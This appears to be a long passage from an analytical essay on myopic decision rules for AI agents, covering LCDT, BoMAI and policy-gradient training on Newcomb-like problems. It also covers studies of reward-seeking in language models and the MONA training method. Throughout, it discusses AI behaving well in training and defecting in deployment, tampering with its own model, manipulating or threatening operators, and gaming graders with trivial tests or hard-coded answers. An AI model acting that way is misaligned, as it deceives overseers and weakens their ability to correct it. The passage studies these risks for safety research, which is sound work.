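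The result changes when the agent has to imitate HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised process in which a person answers a question with the help of perfect copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Some AI safety researchers use HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. The agent contains a model of HCH and scores 1 if its answer matches the model's, but it can now also rewrite the people inside the model. Suppose the model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time. The agent can expect to score 0.7 if it leaves the model alone and 1 if it makes everyone in the model always give the same answer, so a CDT agent tampers with the model.

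This gain arises because the score depends on the model inside the agent, and it involves no scan or copy of the agent. If the agent wanted to match what HCH itself would say, corrupting its model would only lead it to worse answers. Everitt and colleagues' chess program was in a similar position when it judged success by whatever utility function it would have after modifying itself.

An LCDT agent is indifferent in all these problems. Choosing an algorithm affects the agent's own later decision, and changing the model of HCH affects the decisions of the people in it, but the cut removes both effects. Shimi and Hubinger expect the agent to do nothing in such cases, because that takes the least effort.

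Two further problems test for deception. In repeated imitation, the agent must match a person's choices over, for example, ten rounds. In the first nine, the agent knows what she will do and scores 1 for each match. In the tenth, a match scores 100. She copies the agent if it got all nine earlier rounds wrong, and otherwise chooses at random. Matching her in the first nine rounds therefore leads to an average total of 9 + 50 = 59, while failing all nine on purpose leads to 100. A CDT agent fails on purpose. An LCDT agent thinks it cannot affect what she does in the tenth round, so it matches her in the first nine.

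In the other problem, the agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer sees its action, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, while cooperating there earns nothing and leads on to deployment. Defecting in deployment earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. With one decision of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p can expect

p + 4p(1 − p),

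which is highest at p = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger give one third, which is the answer for the usual payoffs of the puzzle they adapted, the absent-minded driver.) On either figure, the agent often behaves well in training and then defects in deployment. Shimi and Hubinger want it to defect every time, because developers can see a defection in training and correct it. An LCDT agent does so. It thinks its choice makes no difference in training, where the effects run through the overseer, and it gains 4 by defecting in deployment.

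Shimi and Hubinger also consider a weaker rule, LCDT[N], which lets the agent trace its influence through N other decisions before cutting it off. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and as N grows the rule approaches CDT.

| Problem | CDT | LCDT[1] | LCDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate a person, may rewrite itself | Leaves itself alone | Leaves itself alone | Indifferent |
| Seek approval, may rewrite itself | Leaves itself alone | Rewrites itself | Indifferent |
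| Imitate HCH, may rewrite itself and its model | Rewrites | Rewrites | Indifferent |
| Repeated imitation | Fails early on purpose | Fails early on purpose | Matches every time |
| Training or deployment | Sometimes cooperates | Sometimes cooperates | Always defects |

One extra step of influence is thus enough to bring back most of the problem. With HCH, that step lets the agent see that a rewrite changes the answer it has to match. Shimi and Hubinger don't derive the result for approval-seeking, where the argument that CDT wouldn't rewrite itself seems to apply to LCDT[1] as well.

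Shimi and Hubinger also reject several rules that cut differently. Symmetric CDT assumes that no agent can influence any other, so it fails at imitating HCH, which consists of people consulting each other. Nash LCDT makes the cuts and then assumes that everybody else will do whatever is worst for the agent. On some of the problems, this gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another.

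### Which offers still tempt the agent

Shimi and Hubinger do not apply LCDT to predictors, inspectors or buyers, but its implications for these cases follow from its definition. For an episode-limited CDT agent, a rewrite is worth Σ sᵢ·gᵢ − c, where each term of the sum requires somebody to examine or copy the agent and then act on the result. An LCDT agent treats that person's action as unaffected by its own decision. If it correctly labels everybody involved as an agent, every term disappears and only the cost c remains, so it has no reason to turn itself into Son-of-CDT.

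Three earlier cases show that the labels matter a great deal. In the first, an inspector pays the agent to give up a shortcut. In the second, a user adds a point to the agent's rating for a policy that harms the next episode. The third is the plan to press DEFERENCE and make the successor defer in turn, which we assume here is sure to succeed. The table gives the agent's gain from going along in each case, before costs.

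| | Episode-limited CDT | LCDT, other party labelled an agent | LCDT, other party modelled as machinery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector rewards a commitment | +3 | 0 | +4 |
| User buys a policy for the next episode | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Successor made to defer | +8 | −2 | +8 |

The middle column shows the results designers want. In the right-hand column, an automatic code checker has replaced the inspector, a script awards the extra point, and the agent models its successor as a program to configure. The cut applies to none of these, so the agent again has all three temptations.

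With the automatic checker, an LCDT agent has a stronger incentive to rewrite itself than a CDT agent does. A CDT agent predicts that the rewrite will make it give up the shortcut, and subtracts a point for that. An LCDT agent treats its own later decision as fixed by the prior. It expects the rewrite to change the code that the checker reads but not its later behaviour, so it counts the full rise in the expected payment, from 0.5 to 4.5 points. The cut makes the agent ignore any costs of self-modification that come through its later decisions, as well as any benefits.

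Removing the time limit would not help. A CDT agent that cared about all episodes equally would refuse a point now in exchange for a policy that would lose its successor 10 points. An LCDT agent with the same goal would take the point from the script, because the loss comes through its successor's decisions, which it thinks it cannot affect.

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT loses all its guarantees if the labels are wrong. For example, an agent that models a person as small mechanical parts, none of which is an agent, is free to deceive her. They suggest that large language models may learn to recognise agents anyway, because so much human writing is about them. They also suggest training the agent to copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere, which would err on the side of cutting too many causal links. That would help with the script and the successor, but each added label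 also reduces what the agent can accomplish.

### Indifference and refusal

*Open Problems with Myopia* called for an agent that never turns itself into another kind of agent. An LCDT agent sees no reason to do so, which is a weaker property.

A critic in the comments on the LCDT post asks what happens if the agent can delete itself to free up disk space. The agent assumes that its future self will behave the same way whatever it does now. By its reckoning, it gains a little space and loses nothing, so it deletes itself. In general, it will accept any amount of harm caused through agents in return for a tiny benefit that comes about in some other way.

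Hubinger replies that this is fine, because LCDT is supposed to produce an agent that never deceives, and making it behave well is a separate job. An agent willing to delete itself will do so in training, where developers can see it and correct it. But if the agent's first chance to overwrite its decision rule for a little disk space comes in deployment, developers will not have seen it do so or had a chance to correct it.

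Hubinger also argues that an agent using LCDT from the start should keep using it, because under LCDT it can never believe that modifying itself would accomplish anything. This removes the motive for choosing a new decision rule but does not prevent the agent from destroying or replacing its current rule as a by-product of something else.

Researchers who want AI systems to accept correction often aim to make them indifferent to it. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) describes the key as making the system effectively indifferent to the intervention, so that it tries neither to cause it nor to prevent it. This works well for a shutdown switch that only the developers can press, but an agent's code and memory can also be changed by other people or by accident.

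### What the agent can no longer do

An agent that sees no point in asking someone to open a door will be little use as an assistant. The problem is worst when a person sets its reward directly. Another commenter points out that an LCDT agent would then be indifferent between all its options, because it would think that nothing it did could change the reward. The label that stops a user from using her rating to get the agent to adopt a policy also stops the rating from guiding the agent's work.

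This makes LCDT hard to combine with the method of Farquhar and colleagues, in which an overseer approves or disapproves each step. In Shimi and Hubinger's own tests, LCDT chooses correctly when a formula computes approval from the action, but has no preference when a person gives the approval. Developers could train a model to predict the overseer's approval and have the agent treat that model as machinery, but then the agent would again have a reason to manipulate whatever produces its reward.

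Planning over several steps also suffers, because the agent thinks it cannot affect its own later decisions. Its plans therefore depend on its prior about what it will do later. If it expects to do nothing after the present moment, it will not start anything that needs a second step, and it may not even gather information to use later. If it expects to go on acting much as it does now, it can make long plans. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because it expects its next self to continue. Say the first step subtracts 1 point from the agent's score and the finished factory adds 10. Starting is then worthwhile if the agent thinks its later self has more than a 10 percent chance of finishing. The factory's payoff does not depend on another agent's decisions, so the cut does not prevent the plan. A prior that allows useful work can therefore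 also allow the long-term plans that designers wanted to exclude.

Shimi and Hubinger's answer is to use LCDT agents as simulators. An agent whose only goal is to give the answer HCH would give does not need to influence anybody, and under LCDT it has no reason to tamper with what it is imitating. If HCH's answers are wise and helpful, the agent's answers will be too.

The critic who raised the disk-space example doubts that this works. To imitate HCH efficiently, the agent would have to build and adjust a simulation of people thinking. An accurate simulation of a person behaves as the person does, so a test that classifies people as agents should classify simulated people as agents too. The LCDT agent would then assume that it could not affect their answers, and would adjust the simulation badly. If the test missed the simulated people, it might also miss real people whom the agent modelled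 in enough detail. Hubinger called this a real concern. He suggested that simulating people without using agents would be safer, but granted that it might be impossible to do efficiently. The critic's objection seems to me the most damaging, because it applies to the one use for which Shimi and Hubinger recommend the rule.

### Planning in a world that does not add up

The same critic argues that an LCDT agent has to believe contradictory things. For example, suppose an agent is deciding whether to burn a kite whose owner will fly it if it still exists. The agent's prior gives burning a 10 percent chance. When the agent considers burning the kite, its diagram shows the kite destroyed. But the agent must keep its prior about the owner's decision, so it also expects, with 90 percent confidence, that she will fly the kite.

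Almost anything an agent does will eventually change somebody's options. The critic concludes that an agent that thinks it cannot influence other agents must either believe that it cannot influence anything or contradict itself. Its predictions can then depend on how it draws the diagram, even when the facts are the same. If an arrow runs straight from "delete myself" to "free disk space", the agent counts the free space as a gain and deletes itself. If the path runs through its later self, and the diagram labels that self an agent, the cut removes the gain and the agent does not delete itself.

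Hubinger accepts the contradiction. He says that it appears only when the agent decides and does not affect how the agent learns, and that an agent that merely imitates HCH does not need to change anyone's options. Shimi denies that there is a contradiction in the model the agent uses to decide. Shimi argues that once the agent has drawn the diagram and made the cuts, it decides using only the cut diagram, which does not contain the facts that would show the cuts to be false.

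Another commenter objects that an agent clever enough to build a causal model would notice the missing arrows and put them back. Hubinger answers that the agent knows about those arrows and does not act on them. Anyone who thinks it would abandon LCDT has to show that LCDT would recommend that. This is a fair reply about the decision rule, but LCDT does not govern how the agent draws the diagram or assigns the labels. An agent that came to model its successor as a configuration file would recover its influence over that successor while still following LCDT exactly.

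### Closing the channel instead

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, restrict what the agent can reach. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), tries to maximise its reward for the current episode and plans using only the world-model it considers most probable. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

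The agent therefore cannot affect the outside world until it has received all its rewards for the episode, so any power it gained there would come too late to help it. This isolation also removes motives to self-modify. An outside inspector cannot read the agent's code and pay it within the episode, and a user who wants to buy its successor's policy cannot get in. The operator could still offer it something to modify itself, but the agent can only print to a screen and cannot edit itself.

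One route remains open because the computer stores the rewards in memory, which somebody could change later. The agent might trick the operator into starting some process after he leaves that will overwrite this episode's reward with the maximum. Whether the agent would want to do this depends on what it thinks reward is. One world-model treats reward as the number the operator gives, and another treats it as the number the computer ends up storing. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models predict everything the agent has seen equally well, so the agent cannot tell from experience which is right.

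Cohen and colleagues address the problem through the agent's prior. Each world-model is a program that can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. The prior weight of a model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight if β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells, and so start with less weight, than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. An agent that plans with the latter model sees nothing to gain from events outside.

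### What the theorem assumes

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode bring about. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the agent always plans with a benign model. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and so is the policy of a human mentor who takes over in some episodes to help it explore.
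- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.
- The room keeps information in while the door is closed.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The second is the most open to doubt. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) look for evidence for it in a public leaderboard of agents trained on ten simulated tasks. For each task, they take the smallest neural network that performed above the median. For the simplest tasks, whose states have two to four dimensions, the widest layers of these networks had 8 to 24 units. For two walking tasks with 24 dimensions, they had 400 and 1,600. This pattern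 fits the idea that larger environments take more memory to model, but the tasks are unrelated, and the programmers chose the widths. The assumption concerns one environment contained in another, and Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that.

The theorem also does not establish when the agent will become safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, probably long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

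### What the box leaves open about successors

The theorem assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, so the same algorithm runs in every episode. It therefore does not show that the agent would keep its decision rule if it could change it. The safety of later episodes depends on the box and on the people who maintain it.

Without the box, an episode-limited agent could have a strong reason to create another agent. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post where Cohen presented the design, Wei Dai asks about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Cohen answers that either debater would have an incentive to get the judge to build another AI, which could take over, replace the judge and settle the debate in that debater's favour. The debater would want this successor for the reward within the episode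 and would not care what it did afterwards. In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues put both debaters in the room with the judge and make both lose if the door opens early, so that no successor could arrive in time.

Inside the box, the agent is indifferent to whether it creates a successor. Suppose it can print either of two answers. The first earns a reward of 0.98. The second earns 0.99 and also convinces the operator that he should relax the system's restrictions before the next episode. The agent prints the second because it earns more reward. It isn't trying to change its successor, but it wouldn't give up any reward to avoid doing so.

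Dai considers this sort of side effect likely. He puts the chance above 90 percent that, given long enough answers and enough exchanges, the agent's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it, such as persuading the operator of a worldview in which the agent deserves full reward. The operator might then carry that view outside. Cohen replies that the agent would be optimising only for reward in the room, and that effects nobody is optimising for are rarely catastrophic. This is somewhat reassuring about human extinction but less so about successors, because a persuaded operator already has access to the machine and could change it without extraordinary skill.

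Cohen and colleagues raise the related worry that the agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewarded it, and would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They think this is not extremely dangerous, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. To do that, he would have to recognise everything he did on the agent's behalf, including any change he made to the system on the agent's recommendation.

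Running LCDT inside the box would not be enough to solve these problems. The operator who decides the reward is an agent, so an LCDT agent would have no preference about what to print. For simple tasks, Cohen and colleagues allow a program to give the reward instead. An LCDT agent could then work normally, as long as it did not label the program an agent. It would have no reason to manipulate anyone who read its answers, but it would still print whatever the program scored highest, even if a reader then used that answer to rewrite the agent.

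## The reply that training does the modifying, not the agent

The agents considered so far examine their own decision rule and replace it if they expect another to work better. Language models instead acquire their dispositions through training, in which an optimiser (a program separate from the model) runs the model on a batch of tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A designer might therefore reply that the old argument about self-modification concerns a choice trained models never face.

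Much of this reply is right. A model in training may conclude halfway through a task that it would do better as an agent that keeps bargains, but that conclusion affects its weights only through the reward its later acts earn. The optimiser makes high-scoring acts more likely whatever reasoning led to them. It also works against the dispositions that worry designers. In the button game, refraining earns a model one point less than pressing would in the same episode, so training makes it press more often. If a causal reasoner did turn itself into an agent that gives up reward for its neighbours, further training would reverse the change.

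Whether that last claim holds depends on what the training method compares. Some methods compare different acts by the same model and others compare whole models, and the two kinds of method can favour opposite dispositions.

### Paying the driver during training

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. In the basic version, as Redwood Research describes it, the optimiser strengthens each act in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards from that act onwards. This return leaves out any reward that came before the act. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards, so the return for paying doesn't include the benefit of being rescued.

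Suppose a model goes through the hitchhiker's problem many times in training and pays in the city with probability p. The driver knows the model well enough to respond to p, and she gives it a lift with probability

L(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

which is 99 percent for a model certain to pay and 1 percent for one certain not to. With death again as bad as losing $1,000,000, the model's expected result in dollars is

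J(p) = −1,000·p·L(p) − 1,000,000·(1 − L(p)).

Raising p means more payments but also more lifts, so the slope of J has two parts:

dJ/dp = 0.98 × (1,000,000 − 1,000p) − 1,000·L(p).

A policy-gradient optimiser follows only the second part. The model decides whether to pay only after the driver has taken it to the city. Among the runs that reach the city, those in which it pays end up $1,000 worse off than those in which it doesn't. The driver's response to p was the same in all of these runs, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

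| Chance of paying | Chance of a lift | Expected result | True slope | Slope the optimiser follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | −$10,990 | +978,030 | −990 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −$500,250 | +979,010 | −500 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −$990,000 | +979,990 | −10 |

In every row the model would do better with a higher p, but the optimiser pushes p down. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* later concluded likewise that policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents not to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker or in counterfactual muggings. The commenter added that selection among whole policies might produce collusion instead. A process that trained many models and copied those with the best totals would keep the model that pays, because its total is −$10,990 rather than −$990,000.

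Training that compares acts therefore evaluates them much as CDT does, with the driver's decision held fixed. This supports the reply, but an awkward consequence is that the optimiser, while removing unprofitable commitments, also reinforces profitable ones wherever the model has some way of making them. Suppose the model can set up an automatic payment while still in the desert, and the driver checks for one with 99 percent accuracy. Training evaluates this act too. Runs with the automatic payment average −$10,990 and runs without it average −$990,000, so the optimiser strengthens the habit of setting it up. A note saying "pay the driver" would not last, because the optimiser would also strengthen the habit of ignoring it in the city. Training would thus teach the model to bind itself by means that its later acts cannot undo, which is what a causal reasoner would choose for itself.

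### Learners that face a predictor

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic reinforcement learners on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper reports that in both, the learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility. It suggests using techniques from causal decision theory where that result is unwelcome.

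A learner's choice depends on what the predictor tracks. If she predicts each act with 99 percent accuracy, the learner will have earned far more on average by taking one box than by taking both. A learner that repeats whatever has paid best will then take one box. It only compares averages, so it needs no view about causation.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied predictors that respond to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, which can randomise their individual acts while anyone with the source code knows the probabilities. In their everyday example, an autonomous car that tries careful driving on random days may find that it prevents accidents and adds little time to its journeys. But other drivers start cutting in front once they learn that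 cars of this type are always careful, and the journeys then take much longer.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that takes one box with probability p finds a prize of 10 in it with that same probability, and taking both boxes adds 5. One box is then worth 10p on average and both are worth 10p + 5, so taking both looks better by 5 whatever p is. But the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

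which is highest when the learner always takes one box. A learner that follows its estimates moves towards taking both and ends up earning 5 where it could have earned 10.

This example illustrates a general result that Bell and colleagues prove about value-based learners, which estimate what each act is worth and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose every act is at least as good as any alternative for an agent following that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone. The only such policy in the copy dilemma is to defect, which is what CDT recommends. So a value-based learner that settles on a policy there will defect, even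 though nobody programmed it to follow CDT.

The learner may not settle, however. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and waits for it there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick a city by a fair coin toss. A common kind of learner nearly always takes its favourite act and otherwise explores at random, so it never mixes evenly and keeps changing its favourite. Bell and colleagues observed learners cycling among the moves in longer and longer swings in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a loss counts ten times as much as a win and the opponent plays with the learner's own probabilities. If training stopped mid-cycle, the model would keep whichever disposition it had at the time.

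A learner that stops exploring can also keep a disposition that CDT rejects. The theorem requires accurate estimates for every act, including those the learner hardly ever takes. Without them, Bell and colleagues can show only that all the acts a policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that always does the same thing meets that condition, including one that always takes one box. This matters for language models because they begin reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining, when they learned to predict text.

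The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, which Bell and colleagues leave for later work, but training in the hitchhiker case also depends on exploration. If the model sets p through a sigmoid function, the usual way of turning a number into a probability, the push on that number is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A model that starts training almost certain to pay will rarely sample a refusal. The optimiser pushes it towards refusal throughout training, but changes it so little that it may still pay at the end.

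### When something selects whole models

In Krueger and colleagues' test, population-based training often led agents to cooperate with their future selves, even though the experimenters had set training to ignore later rewards. Selection among models can therefore override an explicit limit on the time horizon. The outer loop of this training replaced the weakest 20 percent of learners at regular intervals with copies from the strongest 20 percent. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −½, so cooperators can score higher when the loop compares whole learners.

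More frequent replacement and larger populations both made cooperation more common. One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the learners inside it. If it evaluates each learner after ten rounds, it rewards cooperation whose benefits arrived within those ten. But Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even when the outer loop replaced learners after every round, based only on the latest reward. They attribute this to correlation, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its latest reward tends to be high.

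They tested the two explanations separately. With a policy-gradient outer loop that summed rewards over an interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. Some of the Q-learners described earlier also cooperated, even though they had no outer loop and could exploit only the correlation. This does not contradict Bell and colleagues' theorem, which describes where a learner can settle if its estimates become accurate. In the cooperating runs, the estimates for the two moves stayed close together, and the learners kept exploring at a fixed rate of 10 percent.

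Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping as a remedy, moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so a cooperator loses half a point and gives a rival a full point. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain learners, although it still reached as much as 20 percent with ten learners and replacement after every round. The remedy failed in a larger simulation of a news recommender, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made the simulated users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to benefit from changing its audience.

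A post on LessWrong, *ai mistake seeding*, applies the idea to language models. Suppose a judge gives higher marks to an answer that corrects an earlier mistake than to one that was right from the start. Developers usually reward a model only for its last response, so training would teach it to correct mistakes but not to plant them. An outer loop that kept the models with the best results over several stages could also favour planting mistakes, since it would favour models that give up reward in one pass to gain more in another.

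AI companies run a loose version of such a loop when they compare candidate models, keep some and abandon others. This loop is much weaker than the one in Krueger's experiment because there are few candidates and long intervals between selections. Picking the best of 16 models provides at most four bits of information, enough to answer four yes-or-no questions, while an ordinary training run makes a great many updates. But four bits may be enough to choose between dispositions already present among the candidates.

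This could matter in a case Redwood Research describes, where developers who catch a model trying to seize control of its reward may discard it or train against what they saw. The remaining models may include what Redwood calls influence-seekers, which want to keep shaping the AI's behaviour and will give up reward now to survive selection. Such a model acts like an agent that refrains in the button game, because its developers choose among models over a longer period than any episode.

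### Do models come to want reward?

The reply also depends on training producing something like an episode-limited causal reasoner. Such an agent wants reward, wants it only for the current episode, and reasons causally about how to get it. These are separate properties, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In 2021, Xu and Hubinger thought it unlikely that a model would learn the goal of doing well at training itself. They expected this goal to be more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and saw no way for a model to reach it through gradual improvements. Redwood Research has since argued that wanting reward is a rather simple goal, because it applies in every training task. It also gives a reason to expect this goal rather than a long-term one. A model that seeks reward only as a means to power needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward,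 and it may lose that reasoning if training never uses it.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, measured reward-seeking at several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Observing a model's behaviour is not enough for this, because one that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. They therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbook passages according to which graders reward a certain coding style, such as list comprehensions, and some rival authority prefers the opposite style, for-loops. A second copy read documents with these preferences reversed. If f is the coding style, the measure is

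grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the rival does not) − (rate of f when the rival wants f and the grader does not).

If the first copy used list comprehensions 90 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 50 points. Both copies would use them about equally often if the model had only become more aware of them, so the gap would be near zero.

The rival authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. The run had no safety training, and later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small and changed less, so the model had not simply become more deferential. In one evaluation, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after coming across stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

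Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot complete the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint behaved honestly depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. This belief made little difference to the early checkpoint. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model is worse off unless it falsifies regulatory reports. A model like this may keep its promises for years and then, without any change to its decision rule, break them once it believes the grader rewards something else.

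To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known dispositions. Additional training in cheating on tasks raised the average gap for list comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training, which fits the impression of its trainers at Redwood Research that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply. In models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, the largest gap on short programming tasks always favoured the authority the model had been trained to flatter.

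*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for this result to show which part of training matters, but the result does show that such training does not always turn a model into a reward-seeker.

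Variety in training may be part of the explanation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The optimiser reinforces a trick for one kind of programming problem only on problems of that kind, but on every task it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low initial probability if training is diverse enough. Multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor makes up for each tenfold drop in the initial probability.

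### The limit and the rule

None of these measurements shows that a model cares only about the current episode. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, and both would produce a grader gap. The gap is also weak evidence of the time span over which the model wants approval. Redwood Research notes that when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, a model that cares about the return on each act behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode's reward. Training therefore cannot select between these goals based on behaviour.

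The decision rule is harder still to pin down, because CDT and its rivals agree about almost every task that developers use. For example, they all recommend writing code that passes the tests. They disagree only in Newcomb-like problems, so training directly favors one rule over another only there. The comment about Parfit's hitchhiker likewise assumes that training includes such problems. Elsewhere, the model keeps whatever way of reasoning it picked up from human writing, or carries over habits from other tasks.

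Language models do express views on these problems. Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors (2024) compiled *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* and used it to test models from a range of companies. Some of the questions have answers that decision theorists of every school accept, while others test which choice a model favours where the schools disagree. Attitudes differed considerably between models but were consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory more.

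That tendency would be unwelcome in an episode-limited agent. An evidential reasoner in the button game refrains from pressing, because refraining is good news about what its predecessor did. It would cooperate with its neighbours from the start, without modifying itself. But people have written many defences of taking one box, and a model may repeat them without acting on them when its own reward is at stake. The models in the dataset study also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, their answers are a reason not to assume that more capable models become causal reasoners by default.

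So the reply gives the designer a weaker safeguard than it seemed to. Training that compares acts will gradually weaken a commitment that lowers reward, if the model faces the relevant problem in training and tries the alternative often enough. Otherwise, the model could come out of training as an evidential reasoner, a causal reasoner or something that fits neither description cleanly, and training would not favour any of these over the others.

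### What short-sighted optimisation rewards

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, deliberately uses act-level selection by scoring each step only on that step's reward and the overseer's forecast. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the method's designers, explains the programming experiment in more detail. A second language model judges whether the tests are correct, and the code then earns reward for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model being trained often wrote a test for one corner case, such as an empty list, where the answer is zero, and then wrote a program that always returned zero.

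Filan objects that such a trivial test is still correct, so a judge of correctness should give it full marks under MONA too. Lindner agrees that a strict judge would rate trivial and thorough tests alike. He expects the model to avoid trivial tests even then, because it does not start out writing them and MONA gives it no incentive to begin. He thinks the judge probably helped in the actual experiment, since it seems to have rated thorough tests somewhat higher although its instructions mentioned only correctness. On this account, the method's success depended partly on the model's initial tendencies and partly on the judge's preference for thorough tests.

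MONA does not address cheating within a single step. In some runs the model wrote a program with a separate line for each test input, and the experimenters discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner counts flattery as the same kind of cheating, because a flattering answer is rewarded immediately. He expects cheating over many steps to be more severe in future systems and much harder to detect. A longer sequence gives a model more ways to mislead its overseer and can lead to situations the overseer does not understand.

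The overseer's forecast can also be wrong. Filan gives an example from Richard Ngo in which an AI system is writing a novel that will turn out to be pro-AI propaganda. The overseer reads the first paragraph, expects the book to sell well and approves. The first step gets no reward from later steps, but the optimiser has still reinforced the start of a long plan. Lindner answers that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that the plans a system finds by default will probably look odd to her.

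Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that when an agent maximises an overseer's score, its choice depends on two decision theories, the one it uses to choose an act and the one she uses to score it. Suppose an agent faces the boxes and the overseer assigns her score without looking inside. If she reasons evidentially and trusts the predictor, she gives taking one box the higher score. An agent that follows CDT will then take one box, because its act causes the score. If she reasons causally, she scores taking both $1,000 higher, and even an evidential agent will take both. The agent's own decision theory matters again if she opens the box and counts the money before scoring.

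MONA's overseer gives her approval before seeing any outcome, so in training the agent will tend to follow her view of how to act. If she thinks people should keep their promises, she will approve of paying the driver. If she counts the 10 points that pressing the button would take from the next episode, she will disapprove of pressing it. A model trained this way may therefore look far-sighted and committed to its promises when the foresight and commitment are the overseer's. Its behaviour in training would be little evidence of the rule it would follow without her.

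MONA also does not determine what the model comes to want. Lindner confirms that the method concerns outer misalignment, which is bad behaviour that training rewards. It does not concern inner misalignment, which comes from the model's own inclinations and which training need not have rewarded. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use MONA to try to create models that care only about the return on each act. They could then set the approval term to zero in deployment, so that each act would again work towards the reward for the whole episode. Nobody has shown that the resulting models would care only about each act's return. Another comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* expresses doubt that rewarding short-sighted behaviour can reliably produce short-sighted reasoning, at least until researchers better understand which of several equally successful models training tends to find.

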